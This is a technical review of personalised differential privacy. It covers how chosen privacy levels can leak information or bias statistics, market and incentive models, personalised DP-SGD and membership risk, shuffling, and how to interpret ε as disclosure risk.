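He and colleagues argue that a privacy level can reveal sensitive things about the person who chose it, so in their system the device randomises the level as well as the profile. Xue and colleagues' schemes protect only the data, and Du and colleagues explicitly treat each person's window and budget as public. When the level is randomised too, part of the protection must go to it instead of the profile, and the server has to set its weights from levels that may be wrong.

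## When the chosen setting is related to the data

Most of the methods described so far assume that a person's choice of ε is unrelated to their data, but this assumption can fail. *Managing Correlations in Data and Privacy Demand* (Chaudhuri and Courtade, 2025) gives the example of a service that collects body weights, where very heavy and very light people may want more privacy than everyone else. *Hybrid-PDP* (Ding, Chen and Dong, 2026) mentions employees with low performance scores, who have more to lose if the scores are revealed.

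Some people value privacy for its own sake, and they may be the ones with the least to lose from sharing their data. *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy* shows that the "nothing to hide" argument can therefore be wrong in predicting that people share their data if it makes them look good and withhold it otherwise.

A collector can't safely guess who will choose a small ε. But if the choice is related to the data, anyone who knows the relationship can learn something about a contributor's data from the chosen ε itself. The relationship can also bias the collector's statistics.

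### What the setting gives away

Suppose that in the exam survey, 60% of the students who cheated choose an ε of 0.5, like Anna, but only 20% of those who didn't cheat do. Everybody else chooses 2, like Ben. As before, the collector initially believes each student has a 20% chance of having cheated.

| Collector's belief that the student cheated | Anna (ε = 0.5) | Ben (ε = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 20% |
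| After seeing the setting | 43% | 11% |
| After the setting and a "yes" | 55% | 48% |
| After the setting and a "no" | 31% | 2% |

Anna's setting alone triples the odds that she cheated. Her report can then change those odds by a factor of at most 1.65, so even a "no" leaves the collector more suspicious than at the start. Although she asked for more privacy than Ben, the collector suspects her more than him unless her device reports "no" and his reports "yes".

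Her device has still done everything PLDP requires, because the guarantee doesn't cover the setting. Du and colleagues likewise describe the guarantee of PLDP-IDS, their system for repeated reports, as conditional on each person's window and budget. They write that the settings can leak information in all models of personalised privacy, and they leave this problem to future work.

A trusted collector could keep the settings to itself, but the standard definition doesn't require it to. The definition holds everyone's setting fixed and changes one person's data. As Chaudhuri and Courtade point out, a mechanism that ignores the data and publishes the list of settings therefore satisfies the definition, even if the list reveals whose data is sensitive.

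Their main example shows that keeping the list secret isn't enough either. Everyone holds a 0 or a 1. People with a 1 choose ε = 0, which should mean that their data have no effect, and people with a 0 choose an infinite ε. The collector averages the data, weighting each person's value in proportion to their ε, and adds Laplace noise with scale 1 divided by the sum of the settings. It then clips the result to between −1 and 3 and publishes it.

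If anyone holds a 0, the settings sum to infinity, the noise vanishes and the result is exactly 0. (The paper gives 1, but the formula yields 0, and the argument holds for either value.) If everyone holds a 1, the settings sum to zero and the noise is infinitely large, so the result is −1 or 3 with equal probability. Anyone who sees a −1 or a 3 therefore knows that everyone holds a 1, even though everyone asked for perfect privacy.

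The mechanism still satisfies the standard definition, because the definition compares these people with others who chose ε = 0 and hold a 0, and there are no such people in this example.

### Protecting the setting along with the data

Chaudhuri and Courtade propose a different definition, add-remove heterogeneous differential privacy. A dataset is now a collection of pairs (x, ε), each consisting of a person's data and their setting. If D′ is D with one pair (x, ε) added, then for any set S of possible results

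e^(−ε) · Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D) ∈ S]

The inequality resembles the one that Jorgensen and colleagues used, but they assumed that everyone's setting was public and unrelated to the data. Here, adding or removing a person also adds or removes their setting, so a result that depends on the setting has to meet the same limit. The collector can't publish the list of settings, or even the exact number of participants. In the example with the 0s and 1s, adding someone with ε = 0 must leave the probabilities of all results unchanged, so a dataset of a thousand such people must give each result the same probability as an empty dataset does.

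The definition limits how well an attacker can detect a person. Suppose the attacker knows everybody else's record and wants to know whether the dataset also contains Anna's, with her setting of 0.5. Chaudhuri and Courtade prove that no test can be right more than 1/(1 + e^(−ε)) of the time both when her record is there and when it isn't. This limit is 62% for Anna and 88% for Ben.

The protection is weaker against an attacker who already knows how many people took part. This attacker knows that Anna's record exists and only needs to learn which of several possible records it is. Suppose Anna is either a cheat who chose 0.5 or an honest student who chose 2. Replacing one record with the other takes one removal and one addition, so the limit is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, and the published result can change the odds by a factor of up to about 12. If one of the possible settings is infinite, there is no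 limit.

The Sample method, which includes cautious people's records only with some probability, satisfies the new definition. The probability of including Anna's record depends only on her own ε and the cut-off t. The proof compares the results with and without her record, and it does not require her setting to be unrelated to her data.

However, the collector must fix t in advance. Jorgensen and colleagues recommended setting t to the largest or average ε in the dataset, but then one new participant could change t and so change how everyone else is treated. Acharya and colleagues' regression has the same problem, because its weights and noise depend on the sum of all the settings.

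Chaudhuri and Courtade also propose a weighted sum that avoids this dependence. The collector multiplies each person's value by a weight that depends only on that person's ε and never exceeds it, such as 1 − e^(−ε), then adds Laplace noise of a fixed size. To estimate an average, the collector divides this sum by a noisy sum of the weights, and each of the two sums can use half of each person's ε.

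### When the collector is the one who mustn't know

All of this relies on a collector that knows the settings and keeps them out of its results. In the local model, contributors don't trust the collector, but it needs their settings to debias and weight their reports. It normally also knows who sent each report, so the add-remove definition helps little.

Suppose the devices kept their settings secret, and 48% of the reports were "yes". The true rate would be about 10% if everyone had used ε = 0.1, but about 46% if everyone had used ε = 1. The collector could not tell which was right. Chaudhuri and Courtade raise a similar objection to withholding ε in the local model: most of the reports might be little more than noise without the collector realising it.

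Contributors could instead choose a setting before they have any data, for instance when they register for a service, as Jorgensen and colleagues suggested. This may work for a browsing history that doesn't exist yet, but not for body weight or a long-standing illness. People may also foresee what their later data will look like. And the approach works only if they never change their minds. In *Selling Privacy at Auction*, Ghosh and Roth (2010) imagine that Alice visits an oncologist and afterwards puts a much higher value on her privacy, so anyone who notices the change can guess the reason.

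Ding, Chen and Dong's Hybrid-PDP hides each person's chosen ε among decoys. The system gives separate settings to people and to their individual records. Suppose person A wants an ε of 0.1, and the menu runs from 0.001 to 1 in steps of 0.001. The collector publishes 1,000 copies of A, one for each ε on the menu, but puts only the copy with an ε of 0.1 into the dataset. Outsiders can see all the copies and the noisy results, but they can't see which copy is real.

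The public list would look the same whatever A had chosen, so it reveals nothing about A's choice. The results can still reveal a little, because Ding and colleagues' scheme protects the presence of each copy only at that copy's own ε. If an attacker knows that A took part, the limit on how well they can tell whether the real copy is the one at 0.1 or the one at 1 is the sum of the two, 1.1. The scheme also needs a trusted collector who knows which copy is real, so it doesn't work in the local model.

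A device can also randomise the setting before sending it, as in He and colleagues' system for social networks, but this loses some accuracy. If devices had to protect the setting as strictly as the data, the result that Cyffers and Ziani wrote out would apply, and everyone's reports would be almost as noisy as the strictest available setting requires.

### When cautious people have different data

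Even if contributors don't mind revealing their settings, the statistics may be wrong. Suppose half of them choose ε = 0.1 and half choose ε = 1. The true answer is "yes" for 40% of those who chose 0.1 and 10% of those who chose 1, so the overall rate is 25%. If the collector weights the reports by precision, each person who chose 0.1 gets less than a hundredth of the weight of each person who chose 1, and the estimate averages about 10.3%.

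The collector could instead estimate the rate in each group separately and combine the two estimates, weighted by group size. This gives 25% on average, but it includes all the noise from the cautious half. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error of both methods, counting only bias and privacy noise.

| Contributors | Weighted by precision | Weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15.3 points | 22.5 points |
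| 10,000 | 14.8 points | 7.1 points |
| 100,000 | 14.7 points | 2.2 points |

Precision weights are the better choice below about 2,200 people because the alternative is so noisy. Above that, they are worse, and more data hardly improves them. The standard error keeps shrinking while the bias stays at nearly 15 points, so the collector only becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

A small survey may not reveal the problem. With 1,000 people, the estimated difference between the two groups has a standard error of 45 points, so the collector could easily miss a true difference of 30 points. With 100,000 people, the standard error is 4.5 points and the difference would be obvious.

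Du and colleagues try to combine the advantages of both methods. For each privacy group, their system mixes the group's own estimate with those of less cautious groups, choosing the mixture with the smallest estimated error from noise and bias. It then combines the groups' results, weighted by size. The system therefore relies more on other groups when their data look similar. In a test where settings were strongly related to the data, this version was 4.3 to 5.1 times as accurate as their simpler one.

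These corrections work only if the collector knows which reports belong to which group, so keeping people's settings private makes the bias harder to remove. In the example, a collector that knew only that half of the people had chosen each ε would have to debias all the reports together, and would estimate about 13%.

With a trusted collector, Chaudhuri and Courtade had already worked out in a 2024 paper how bad the bias can get. The collector wants the average of n people's values, each between 0 and 1. The settings are given, and an imaginary opponent then assigns the values to people in whatever way does most damage. If the collector publishes a weighted average with Laplace noise, its squared error is, with probability at least 1 − β, at most of the order of

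(Σ |w_i − 1/n|)² + (ln(1/β) · max w_i/ε_i)²

where w_i is person i's weight. The first term is the bias, which grows as the weights move away from equality. The second is the noise, which grows when cautious people get too much weight. They prove that the weights that minimise this sum are optimal up to a constant factor, as long as the smallest achievable error lies between 1/(2n) and 1/4.

Even the best estimator can have an error that does not shrink as more people take part. Suppose half of the people ask for no privacy and the other half ask for almost perfect privacy. If everyone in the first half has a 0, the true average could be anything from 0 to 1/2, depending on the second half, whose data the collector can hardly use. The collector can do no better than guess 1/4, which may be off by 1/4. If the opponent's values are instead shuffled at random among the contributors, the first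 half is a fair sample of everyone, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

As a rule of thumb, they suggest weights proportional to 1 − e^(−ε), which did well in their experiments whether or not settings and data were related. These weights reduce the bias but don't remove it. In a very large sample, the bias of a weighted average is the covariance between people's values and their weights, divided by the average weight. For the two groups above, the bias is −11 percentage points, so the estimate would be about 14% instead of 25%.

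A method that must satisfy the add-remove definition however settings relate to the data cannot, in general, avoid bias. Chaudhuri and Courtade prove this using the number of people in the dataset. Someone who chooses ε = 0 must have no effect on the result, so the collector can't count such people correctly even on average.

The researchers also tested how large the bias might be in practice. They found no public dataset that included both people's data and their privacy preferences, so they asked the language model GPT-4o to generate about 2,200 pairs of a body weight and an ε. In these data, heavier people wanted more privacy, with a correlation of −0.84 between weight and ε. The Sample method with a cut-off of 0.5 was the most accurate, and its error shrank towards zero as the sample grew, while the errors of the weighted averages and of Sample with a cut-off of 2 levelled off. In a similar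 test with 3,000 generated education levels, some error remained even with the best method. The experiments show how the methods behave when the relation is strong, but a language model's guesses are poor evidence of how strong it is among real people.

Using a single ε for everybody doesn't remove the problem, because people who find it too large may not take part. Chaudhuri and Courtade say such a system protects its participants and offers nothing to those who stay away. In the example, if the cautious half refused to take part at ε = 1, the collector would measure 10%, almost the same as with precision weights. It would also have no data from the missing half, whereas personal settings provide at least some noisy reports from them.

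### Why money doesn't solve it

If cautious people are missing from the data, the collector could pay them to contribute. Ghosh and Roth studied this idea with a trusted collector, such as a hospital, that already holds everyone's yes/no data. People can lie about their price, the amount of money they want per unit of ε, but not about their data. Buying from the cheapest sellers would give a biased sample, so the hospital needs to ask everyone's price and pay accordingly. But the price may also reveal private information, as it does for Alice after her visit to the oncologist, and the hospital then has to compensate people for that too.

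Ghosh and Roth prove that this is impossible if prices can be arbitrarily high. Any estimate better than a blind guess needs a total ε of at least ln(4/3), or about 0.29, across all contributors, so the total payment must be at least about 0.29 times the lowest price. If everyone's price is a million dollars, a total payment below about $290,000 has probability zero. But the total payment is one of the published results, and under ε-differential privacy a result that is impossible for one dataset is impossible for all of them. The hospital could therefore never pay less than about $290,000, even to people who would have sold their data for a dollar. The same argument works for any higher price, so no finite payment is possible.

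A cap on prices would make payments possible again, but people whose price is above the cap would stay out, so the sample would still be biased.

Chaudhuri and Courtade object that this theorem uses the standard definition of personalised privacy, which is unsuitable when data and settings are related. The objection doesn't seem to fit, because in the part of the paper that contains the theorem, Ghosh and Roth let a person's data and stated price change together, which the standard definition leaves out. The add-remove definition would probably not make the market work either, because under it too, if a result is impossible for one dataset, it is impossible for all of them, as long as every ε is finite.

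*Redrawing the Boundaries on Purchasing Data from Privacy-Sensitive Individuals* (Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao, 2014) shows that the proof fails if the privacy guarantee allows even a tiny probability of failure, or if outsiders can't see the payments. If payments are secret, the hospital could pay everybody what they ask, but everybody would then have a reason to ask for too much.

A different argument closes both gaps. Suppose the scheme never leaves anyone worse off, and people who don't care about privacy have no reason to lie about that. Start with a population in which everyone's answer is "no" and nobody cares about privacy. Now change one person's answer to "yes" and have them care enormously about privacy. The scheme can't pay this person more than it pays someone who doesn't care, or people who don't care would pretend they did. Since that payment can't make up for a noticeable loss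 of privacy, the person's record must have almost no effect on the estimate.

If the person then becomes indifferent to privacy again but the answer stays "yes", the estimate hardly changes, for the same reason. Repeating both steps for everyone else switches the whole population from "no" to "yes", and the estimate still barely moves. The scheme therefore can't distinguish a population of all "no" from one of all "yes", even though nobody in either cares about privacy.

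Nissim and colleagues found a partial solution for cases where one answer is clearly the more sensitive. They assume that HIV-positive patients value their privacy at least as much as HIV-negative ones, and that patients mind revealing their price only if doing so reveals their status. The hospital offers everyone the same sum, uses the true answers of those who accept, counts everyone who refuses as negative, and adds noise to the total. A positive patient who refuses loses no privacy, because they affect the published number exactly as a negative patient would.

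Refusals lead to an undercount. If 100 of 1,000 patients are HIV-positive and 40 of them refuse the offer, the published figure will be around 60. A larger budget would persuade more of them to accept, but Nissim and colleagues prove that even under these assumptions, no truthful scheme with finite payments can be accurate for every possible set of prices.

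## How contributors' choices affect one another

A contributor's ε limits how much a result can reveal about them, whatever anyone else chooses. Their actual risk may be well below that limit, and in some systems other people's settings determine how far below. Contributors' settings also affect the accuracy of the statistics, so each person has a reason to ask for more privacy and rely on others to keep the statistics accurate.

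### Training a model on unequal settings

The clearest case comes from machine learning with a trusted collector. DP-SGD, the standard method for differentially private training, updates a model in many small steps. In each step, it picks a random batch of records and calculates how each one would change the model. It shrinks any change above a fixed size, sums the changes, adds random noise and uses the result to update the model.

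*Have it your way* (Boenisch, Mühl and colleagues, 2023) adapts this method to personal settings in two ways. In the version called Sample, the noise is the same for everyone, but the program uses cautious people's records in fewer steps. (Jorgensen and colleagues' method of the same name draws records only once, before the analysis begins.) The average batch size stays fixed because it affects how well the model learns, so if some people's records appear less often, other people's have to appear more often.

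Suppose there are 10,000 records and an average batch has 100. For a given amount of noise, suppose the program can use a relaxed person's record twice as often as a cautious person's. If 2,000 people are cautious, each relaxed person's record enters 1.11% of the batches. If 8,000 are cautious, it enters 1.67%. The program uses relaxed people's records more often in the second case, but their ε is the same, so it has to add more noise to each batch to stay within that ε.

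### One point on a curve

This would make no difference to anyone's risk if the guarantee described that risk completely. But the guarantee for DP-SGD has a second number, δ:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The δ allows rare results that reveal more than ε alone would permit. A mechanism satisfies the inequality for many pairs of ε and δ, with a smaller δ for a larger ε. These pairs form a curve called the privacy profile, and a guarantee that states one pair specifies only one point on the curve.

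The inequality allows very different ways of publishing Ben's answer to a yes/no question. One simple method publishes his true answer with probability 8% and otherwise publishes nothing. Another always publishes an answer, which is true 89% of the time. For ε = 2, both satisfy the inequality with δ = 0.08 but not with any smaller δ. The table gives the smallest possible δ for other values of ε.

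| ε | True answer, published 8% of the time | Noisy answer, always published |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0 |

Someone who initially thinks "yes" and "no" are equally likely will guess Ben's answer correctly 54% of the time in the first case and 89% of the time in the second. A contract that promised Ben (2, 0.08) would allow either case.

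When the dataset contains more cautious people, the Sample version of DP-SGD uses a given record more often, but with more noise. Roughly speaking, this makes it less like the occasional true answer and more like the noisy answer.

### How much the other settings matter

*Your Privacy Depends on Others* (Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues, 2026) calculates the size of this effect for a typical small training run, with 50,000 records, batches of 128 and five passes through the data. It considers people with ε = 8 and a δ of one in a trillion, who face the best possible membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether a given record was used in training. The attack's success is measured as the share of training records it recognises minus the share of other records it wrongly flags. This difference ranged from about 15 to 40 percentage points, depending on what everyone else had chosen.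 It was largest when most of the others had chosen very strong protection, so people who choose weak protection are most exposed when few others do the same.

The team then trained real models on nine datasets, including credit records, speech and medical images. They gave each record one of two privacy settings at random and varied the share of records with the stricter one. To measure a record's risk, they trained hundreds of models, about half of them without that record, and compared the models' outputs. In nine of the ten experiments, a larger share of strict settings significantly raised the risk for records with either setting. The exception was one of the two experiments with handwritten digits.

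Other people's settings can raise Ben's risk by accident, so somebody could also raise it on purpose. A collector may always give people more privacy than they asked for, and contributors may choose whatever settings they like. Either the collector or a large enough group of contributors could therefore arrange the other settings to expose one person more, without violating anyone's privacy guarantee. Kaiser and colleagues tested manipulation by the collector on a dataset of credit card defaults. They targeted 1,000 records one at a time, tried four settings for everyone else, and trained 256,000 models in all. The manipulation made membership inference easier for 62% of the targeted records. It had no effect on the others, probably because a model reveals little about many ordinary records in any case.

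The 62% figure comes from an experiment in which the targeted people had an ε of 32. That setting permits almost any leak, so the risk changed but stayed far below a very high limit. The tiny δ also matters, and Kaiser and colleagues chose it partly because it makes the effect easier to measure. In a theoretical comparison of different mixes of settings, the gap between the lowest and highest risk was 16 percentage points with a δ of one in a trillion, but 7 points with a δ of one in a thousand. Manipulation also makes the model less accurate. In the earlier experiment on the same credit data, raising the share of strict settings from 20% to 80% cut accuracy from 72% to 67%.

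### Removing the dependence or limiting it

The other method that Boenisch and colleagues proposed, Scale, largely avoids the problem. It uses everyone's records equally often but shrinks a cautious person's changes to the model further. Let σ_u be the noise that person u would need in ordinary DP-SGD with a size limit of c. If the program uses a common noise level σ, it sets u's personal size limit to

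c_u = σ·c / σ_u

A change in other people's settings may change σ, but it changes c_u in the same proportion, so the ratio of noise to size limit stays at σ_u/c. This ratio determines u's whole curve. When Kaiser and colleagues repeated their experiments with Scale, a trend remained, but it was about a tenth as large. They attributed the remaining trend to differences in how the models learn. In past experiments, however, Sample has usually produced more accurate models than Scale.

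Even without a fixed batch size, each person's curve in Sample would still depend on other people's settings, as long as the program uses everybody's settings to pick one noise level for all. *Personalized DP-SGD using Sampling Mechanisms* (Heo, Seo and Whang, 2023) has no fixed batch size, but its program computes a cut-off from everyone's remaining ε at the start of each round. The cut-off determines both the noise and how likely the program is to use each cautious person's record. Fixing the cut-off in advance, which Chaudhuri and Courtade advise for a different reason, would also help here.

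Kaiser and colleagues suggest keeping Sample but adding a third number to the promise, a limit on how far a person's risk may drift. The comparison is with an ordinary mechanism that gives everyone that person's ε and δ. For each rate of false alarms α, let f(α) be the lowest rate of missed records that an attacker could achieve against the ordinary mechanism, and let g(α) be the same for the personalised one. The extra risk is the smallest κ for which

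f(α + κ) − κ ≤ g(α)

at every α. If the limit is 0.05, personal settings can lower both of the attacker's error rates by at most five percentage points each, so the measure of success used above can rise by at most ten. (The full definition applies the same limit in the other direction, so the risk can't fall much below the ordinary level either.) A collector that can't stay within the limit could switch to Scale or add public records with suitable settings. This would make the promise more informative, but it would also give contributors a third number to understand, and the team says that a practical defence is still an open problem.

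### Hiding among other people's noise

In the local model, each contributor's device fixes their whole curve. The measure of success used above is 76 percentage points for Ben and 24 for Anna, whatever anyone else chooses. (The device does have to settle on its randomiser without looking at other people's settings, because two randomisers with the same ε can have different curves.)

The exception is a system that shuffles the reports. An intermediary collects them, removes the names, mixes up the order and passes them on. The collector then sees that there were, say, 4,812 "yes" reports, but not which one was Ben's. *Hiding Among the Clones* (2020) analyses how much this adds to the protection from the devices. For n people who all use the same ε, written ε_L here, *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model* (2026) gives the guarantee after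 shuffling as

ε = ln(1 + 4(e^(ε_L) − 1)·√(2 ln(4/δ)) / √((e^(ε_L) + 1)·n) + 4/n)

as long as ε_L is not too large for the size of the group. With a δ of one in 100,000, shuffling reduces an ε of 2 to 0.37 among 10,000 people and to 0.04 among a million.

The extra protection comes from other people's noise. A device like Anna's, which gives the wrong answer 38% of the time, behaves as if it reported a fair coin flip 76% of the time and the true answer otherwise. Ten thousand people like Anna therefore add about 7,600 coin flips, which make any one person's report hard to pick out. Ten thousand people like Ben add only about 2,400. More cautious contributors lower Ben's risk here, whereas in the Sample version of DP-SGD they raise it. This protection is less secure than that of his own ε, because if the others gave the collector their true answers and coin flips, the collector could subtract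 their reports and Ben would be left with only the protection of ε = 2.

The simplest way to handle personal settings is to assume everybody uses the largest ε in the group, but this ignores most of the protection that Anna's noise gives the others. *Echo of Neighbors* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) instead adds up how much each person's noise protects the others. *Enhanced Privacy Bound for Shuffle Model with Personalized Privacy* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tightens the result. For 10,000 people with settings spread evenly between 0.5 and 2, it guarantees an ε of 0.03 and a δ of two in a million after shuffling. The best earlier method gave the same ε with a δ of seven in 10,000. These figures are so low partly because the devices in this test add Gaussian noise, which is much larger than Laplace noise at the same ε.

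Even when all contributors choose the same local ε, that value does not determine how much shuffling improves privacy. *Analysis of Shuffling Beyond Pure Local Differential Privacy* (2026) calls it "a rather crude descriptor" for this purpose, since two randomisers with the same ε can differ in how well they hide other contributors' reports.

Shuffling also makes it harder to use reports of unequal quality. In the *Echo of Neighbors* system, the intermediary shuffles the settings separately from the reports, so the collector knows which values of ε people chose but can't match them to reports. It can correct the overall average, but it can't give more precise reports more weight. In the earlier example with three privacy levels, equal weights more than tripled the error. Shuffling each level separately would let the collector weight the reports, but each person's report would then be mixed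 with fewer others.

### Leaving the accuracy to others

In the model by Bassily and colleagues, contributors who themselves want the result, such as hospitals that pool data on a rare disease, add too much noise. The excess depends on the size of the group.

In the version that fits the local model, k members each add Laplace noise to a number and share the plain average. Each suffers a privacy cost of c·ε and a cost equal to the variance of the average. One member's noise adds 2/(k²ε²) to that variance, so a member who considers only their own costs minimises

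2/(k²ε²) + c·ε

and chooses ε = (4/(k²c))^(1/3). A planner who cares about everyone counts the harm from the noise k times, once for each member, and chooses (4/(kc))^(1/3). The planner's ε is larger by a factor of the cube root of k, which is 10 in a group of 1,000.

The next table applies these formulas to groups in which everyone has c = 1. Variances are scaled so that a person who stays out and relies on their own data has a variance of 1.

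| Members | ε if each chooses | Variance | ε if a planner chooses | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.76 | 1.48 | 1.10 | 0.88 |
| 30 | 0.16 | 2.5 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 7.9 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

When members choose their own privacy parameters, a bigger group produces a worse estimate. Each member's noise has less effect on the estimate as the group grows, so members add more noise, faster than averaging can remove it. In all three groups, the members would do better alone and would leave. Bassily and colleagues prove that large groups in the local model can't do substantially better than this, even if some members are harmed more than others by losing privacy. Free choice works only if each member's harm from lost privacy shrinks faster than the square root of the group's size grows. That could happen if other people's noise helps hide each member's data, as it does with shuffling.

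With a common ε, members of the larger groups can be better off staying even if everyone is free to leave. At the planner's ε, a member of the group of 1,000 has a total cost of about 0.24, compared with 1 for staying out. The group of three isn't worth forming even at the planner's ε. People with unusual preferences may still leave. In an example with five people, four have c = 0.1 and one has c = 0.4. The best common ε for the group as a whole is 1.71, but it gives the fifth person a total cost of 1.02, slightly more than the cost of staying out. The designer would have to pick a different ε to keep that person.

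These results probably make free choice look worse than it is, because the model uses a plain average instead of precision weights. Even with weights, people would still be tempted to rely on others. The advantage of a common ε is also less certain than it may seem, because the constant factor that bounds its total cost relative to the planner's can be large. In large groups, that factor is the ratio of the highest to the lowest c, raised to the power 2/3, so it is about 22 if the most cautious person's c is 100 times the least cautious person's.

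### Paying people for a larger ε

When a company runs the survey, contributors may care little about the result, and the company may have to pay them. *Optimal and Differentially Private Data Acquisition* (Fallah, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) works out the best way to do so in both the central and the local model. Each contributor reports c, their cost per unit of ε, and the company, rather than the contributor, then sets each person's ε and payment. The company tries to minimise the squared error of its estimate plus the total it pays.

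People could ask for more money by exaggerating c, so the payments have to make honesty worthwhile. On average over the other people's reports, a person who reports c receives

c·ε(c) + ∫ ε(z) dz − (value of the better estimate)

where the integral runs over all prices z above c. The first term covers the privacy loss, and the second is a bonus for admitting to a low price. Take a simple case in which the platform gives everyone with a price of up to $2 an ε of 0.5 and leaves everyone else out. Leaving aside the value of the estimate, someone whose price is $1 gets $0.50 for the privacy loss and a $0.50 bonus. This is the $1 that they would get by claiming a price of $2, so they gain nothing by lying. For such payments to exist at all, a higher price must never lead to a larger ε.

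The bonuses make cautious people's data more expensive to the platform than their prices suggest. If prices are spread evenly between 1 and 2, the platform treats a price of c as 2c − 1, so a price of 1.5 counts as 2. In the local model, with these adjusted prices written ψ_u, it chooses the settings that minimise

(n + 1) / Σ 1/(V + 2/ε_u²) + Σ ψ_u·ε_u

where V is the variance of one person's true data. The fraction is the squared error with the best weights, multiplied by n + 1 because the n contributors and the platform all benefit from accuracy. Payments thus make the platform take account of the shared benefit that members ignore in the model by Bassily and colleagues. In the optimum, people with lower adjusted prices get a larger ε and more weight, and the platform may leave the most expensive people out.

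One person's ε depends on everybody's reported price, even in the local model. The dependence is stronger in the central model, where a trusted collector adds the noise. If the collector drops an expensive person from a weighted average, the other weights must rise so that they still sum to 1. With the same noise in the result, everyone else then loses more privacy and must be paid more. In the local model, each device has already added its noise, so the collector can change the weights without affecting anyone's privacy. Fallah and colleagues give an example where, because of this difference, a slightly more expensive person gets an ε of zero in the local model but a positive ε in the central model.

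The scheme works only if prices are unrelated to the data, an assumption that avoids the impossibility results for buying data. The platform must also know how prices are distributed in the population, and people must be unable to falsify their data. The last condition is hard to meet in the local model, because a contributor could accept payment for ε = 1 but run the device at ε = 0.1, and a single noisy report would look much the same either way. Bassily and colleagues point to cryptographic proofs that a device has used the agreed randomiser, which would prevent this but make the system more complicated.

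## What a chosen value of ε means as a risk

Schemes that pay people for ε assume that people can say how much a larger ε would harm them, which requires knowing what it would let others learn about them. For a single report in the local model, Bayes' rule gives a precise answer, but what that answer means for a particular person depends on several facts besides ε.

### How far one report can change a suspicion

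Suppose somebody sees Anna's report y and wonders whether her true answer is v or v′. By Bayes' rule,

Pr[v | y] / Pr[v′ | y] = (Pr[y | v] / Pr[y | v′]) · (Pr[v] / Pr[v′])

The left side is the observer's odds after seeing the report, and the last factor is their odds before. Anna's setting limits the factor in between to e^ε, so one report can multiply the odds by at most e^ε. If the observer initially gives "yes" a probability of p, the highest probability they can reach is

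p / (p + (1 − p)·e^(−ε))

*Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) derives the same limit for an observer who wants to know whether a dataset contains someone's record. It also shows that the probability the observer assigns to this can rise by at most (e^(ε/2) − 1)/(e^(ε/2) + 1), whatever its starting value. The table shows both limits and a measure of how well a guesser can do.

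| ε | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Highest belief, starting from 1% | Largest rise from any start | Most "yes" people caught with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% | 2.5 points | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 1.6% | 12.4 points | 1.6% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% | 24.5 points | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 6.9% | 46.2 points | 7.4% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 35.5% | 76.2 points | 54.6% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 96.8% | 96.4 points | 99.97% |

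At ε = 1, a suspicion of 1% can almost triple but stays below 3%. A suspicion of 50% can rise by 23 percentage points, which is a relative increase of less than half. Kazan and colleagues mention critics who think people should care about the rise in percentage points, because a large relative increase in a tiny risk may not matter to them. By that standard, ε = 1 does little harm to someone whom nobody suspects and much more to someone already under suspicion.

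The last column comes from reading ε as a limit on a guesser's error rates. Suppose a school uses the reports from the exam survey to accuse students of cheating. Let α be the share of honest students it accuses and β the share of cheats it misses. The definition of local privacy then requires

1 − β ≤ e^ε·α and 1 − α ≤ e^ε·β

If the two error rates are equal, each is at least 1/(1 + e^ε), which is 27% at ε = 1 and 12% at ε = 2. If the school accuses only 1% of honest students, it can catch at most 7.4% of the cheats at ε = 2, but more than half at ε = 4.

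Error rates don't require anyone to guess a starting probability, but they also don't show how likely an accused student is to be guilty. Suppose 100 of 10,000 students cheated and everyone's ε is 4. The school could catch about 55 of the cheats, but it would also accuse 99 honest students, so only 35.5% of the accused would be guilty. This matches the figure in the column that starts from 1%.

### Why the same ε can mean different risks

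The 50% and 1% columns differ because the observers start with different knowledge, and one contributor may face both kinds of observer. Anna's friends may already be fairly sure that she cheated, while the survey company has no idea. According to *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025), an attacker's success against each target is at most roughly e^ε times what it would be from prior knowledge alone. People whose answers an attacker can already guess are therefore easy targets at any ε. The bound also lets outsiders check a collector's claims, because an attack that reliably exceeds it shows that the stated ε is wrong.

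The risk also depends on the number of possible answers. Under the simple rule for many possible answers, someone who sees a report at ε = 2 and has no other information guesses right 88% of the time with two answers, 45% with ten and 7% with a hundred. But having many possible answers doesn't help if ε is large enough. Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Privacy*, describe a mechanism that publishes a targeted person's true record 99% of the time and, with a million possible records, still satisfies the definition at ε = 14.

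Even with the same ε and the same question, the risk depends on the randomiser. *Beyond Epsilon* (Gonze, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the success rate of the best single guess under seven common methods. With ten equally likely answers, a blind guess is right 10% of the time. At ε = 4, the formulas give a success rate of 86% for the simple rule. For the method that reports a noisy group number, they give 50% with 56 groups, the number that gives the best accuracy at this ε. With only two groups the rate falls to 20%, but the collector also learns much less.

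The limit e^ε applies to the most revealing report and the pair of values that differ most, so many people face a smaller risk. Suppose a device adds Laplace noise to ages between 0 and 100, with ε = 1. A report can change the odds between 0 and 100 by a factor of up to 2.7, but the odds between 30 and 40 by a factor of at most 1.1. The collector would therefore learn very little from Anna's noisy age about whether she is 30 or 40.

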